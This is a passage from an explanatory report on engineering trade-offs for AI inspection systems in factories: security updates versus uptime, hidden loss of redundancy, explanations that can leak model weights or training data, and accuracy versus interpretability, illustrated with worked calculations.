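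They found that adjusting how strongly a system detects and responds to attacks, based on the attacker's behaviour, could significantly improve reliability. Their devices had limited energy and used wireless links, so the numbers do not apply to a factory, but the principle probably does. For example, a factory could make its detector stricter when the authorities warn of attacks.

A safety measure can reduce performance in one respect and improve it in another. On the Fujitsu assembly line, workers have to change the machines' settings for each variant of the product. The Industrial Internet Consortium explains that slowing the line gives them more time and reduces stress injuries, but lowers output. The slower pace also leads to fewer wrong settings and unplanned delays, so the factory can predict more accurately when products will be ready.

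### Patches and uptime

Factories face another conflict when a supplier issues a security update. The Industrial Internet Consortium notes that skipping updates avoids interrupting production but leaves known security problems unfixed. Updates can also introduce new faults.

Delaying a software update can disrupt operations, and so can installing a faulty one. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and the carmaker Renault stopped production at several plants. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

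A rough calculation can help an owner decide whether monthly updates are worth the downtime. If updating and retesting the inspection cell takes two hours a month, the cell loses 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of its time. It would lose 864 hours in a stop as long as Jaguar Land Rover's 36 days. Monthly updates therefore save time on average if they reduce the yearly chance of such a stop by more than about three percentage points. The owner may not know the chance that precisely, but three points is a fairly low threshold for networked equipment with known flaws.

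An update to the safety controller may also affect the existing evidence and require a new assessment, which the calculation leaves out. A factory can ease the conflict by testing updates on a spare controller, installing them during planned stops and restricting network access until then.

### Redundancy that hides its own loss

Reliability can also conflict with transparency. Suppose the inspection cell has three independent cameras and classifiers, and the robot follows the majority. If one classifier fails, the other two outvote it and the cell continues to sort parts correctly. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this effect, called fault masking, can hide a gradual loss of redundancy until the system has none left.

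If each classifier fails once in 1,000 hours on average, the group of three has a 99.98% chance of giving correct verdicts throughout the first eight-hour shift, compared with 99.2% for a single classifier. But if nobody notices and repairs the failures, the group lasts 833 hours on average, less than the 1,000 hours of a single classifier, because the first failure usually comes early and the second leaves the robot without a reliable majority.

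If the cell reports each failure and a technician repairs it in four hours on average, the group lasts about 42,500 hours. Nearly all of the long-term benefit therefore depends on reporting faults before they affect production. These figures assume that the classifiers fail independently, which is doubtful if they were trained on the same images.

However, reporting masked faults increases the number of alarms. The cell could notify the maintenance team instead of alerting the operator, who does not need to act while two classifiers still work.

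### Explanations that reveal a model or its data

Transparency can also conflict with confidentiality. Suppose a supplier's model scores parts by multiplying each of 20 measurements by a secret weight and adding the results to a constant. A competitor who sees only the scores needs 21 suitable parts to work out the 21 secret numbers. If the screen also shows how strongly the score responds to each measurement, the competitor can read off all 20 weights after scoring one part and calculate the constant from that part's score.

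Neural networks are harder to copy, but explanations can still help an attacker. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that gradient-based explanations, which describe how a small change in each input would affect the output, could let an attacker reconstruct some networks with far fewer queries. Counterfactuals carry a similar risk because they show where the boundary between "good" and "defective" lies.

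Explanations can also expose training data. In 2021, Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that some common explanation methods helped an attacker determine whether a model's training data included a particular record. This could matter a great deal for a model trained on data about workers' movements or fatigue, or about a customer's unreleased product, though it matters little for one trained on pictures of bottle caps.

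The five-part definition omits confidentiality, so an auditor using it would record the gain in transparency and miss the leak. A factory can limit the damage without hiding explanations from its own staff. The cell could show heat maps on a local screen, restrict how many explanations each account can request, and block requests from outside the plant.

### Accuracy and interpretability

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as temperatures or pressures. Many engineers believe that a model people can understand has to be less accurate. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this supposed trade-off with a chart in its 2016 announcement of a research programme on explainable AI. Rudin called the chart fictional.

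Medical research offers some evidence that making a model readable can make it safer without a clear loss of accuracy. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that let doctors view the effect of each factor on a graph. It was about as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with. The graphs also revealed that patients with asthma seemed to have a lower risk of death, apparently because they had received more intensive care. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to send home could have put those patients in danger.

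The trade-off is easier to find in image recognition. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the results, so a heat map can show exactly how much each patch contributed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the right label was among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for a standard network of similar design. In the same year, Chaofan Chen and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks it was based on.

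Neither result settles the question for factory inspection. A network that judges patches separately might lose little accuracy on cracks, which are small and local, but it would probably be worse at noticing that two sound components have been swapped. A factory therefore has to compare both kinds of model on its own parts.

If the comparison reveals a trade-off, the owner can estimate whether it is worthwhile. Suppose an interpretable classifier in the inspection cell misses 3% of defects instead of 2%, which means one more missed defect every ten hours, but staff understand it well enough to notice a serious failure, in which it misses 40% of defects, a day sooner. Noticing each failure sooner would prevent about 89 missed defects, which would make up for the lower accuracy only if such failures happened at least once every 37 days. If they were less frequent, the owner would do better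 to keep the more accurate classifier and test it every day with known defects.
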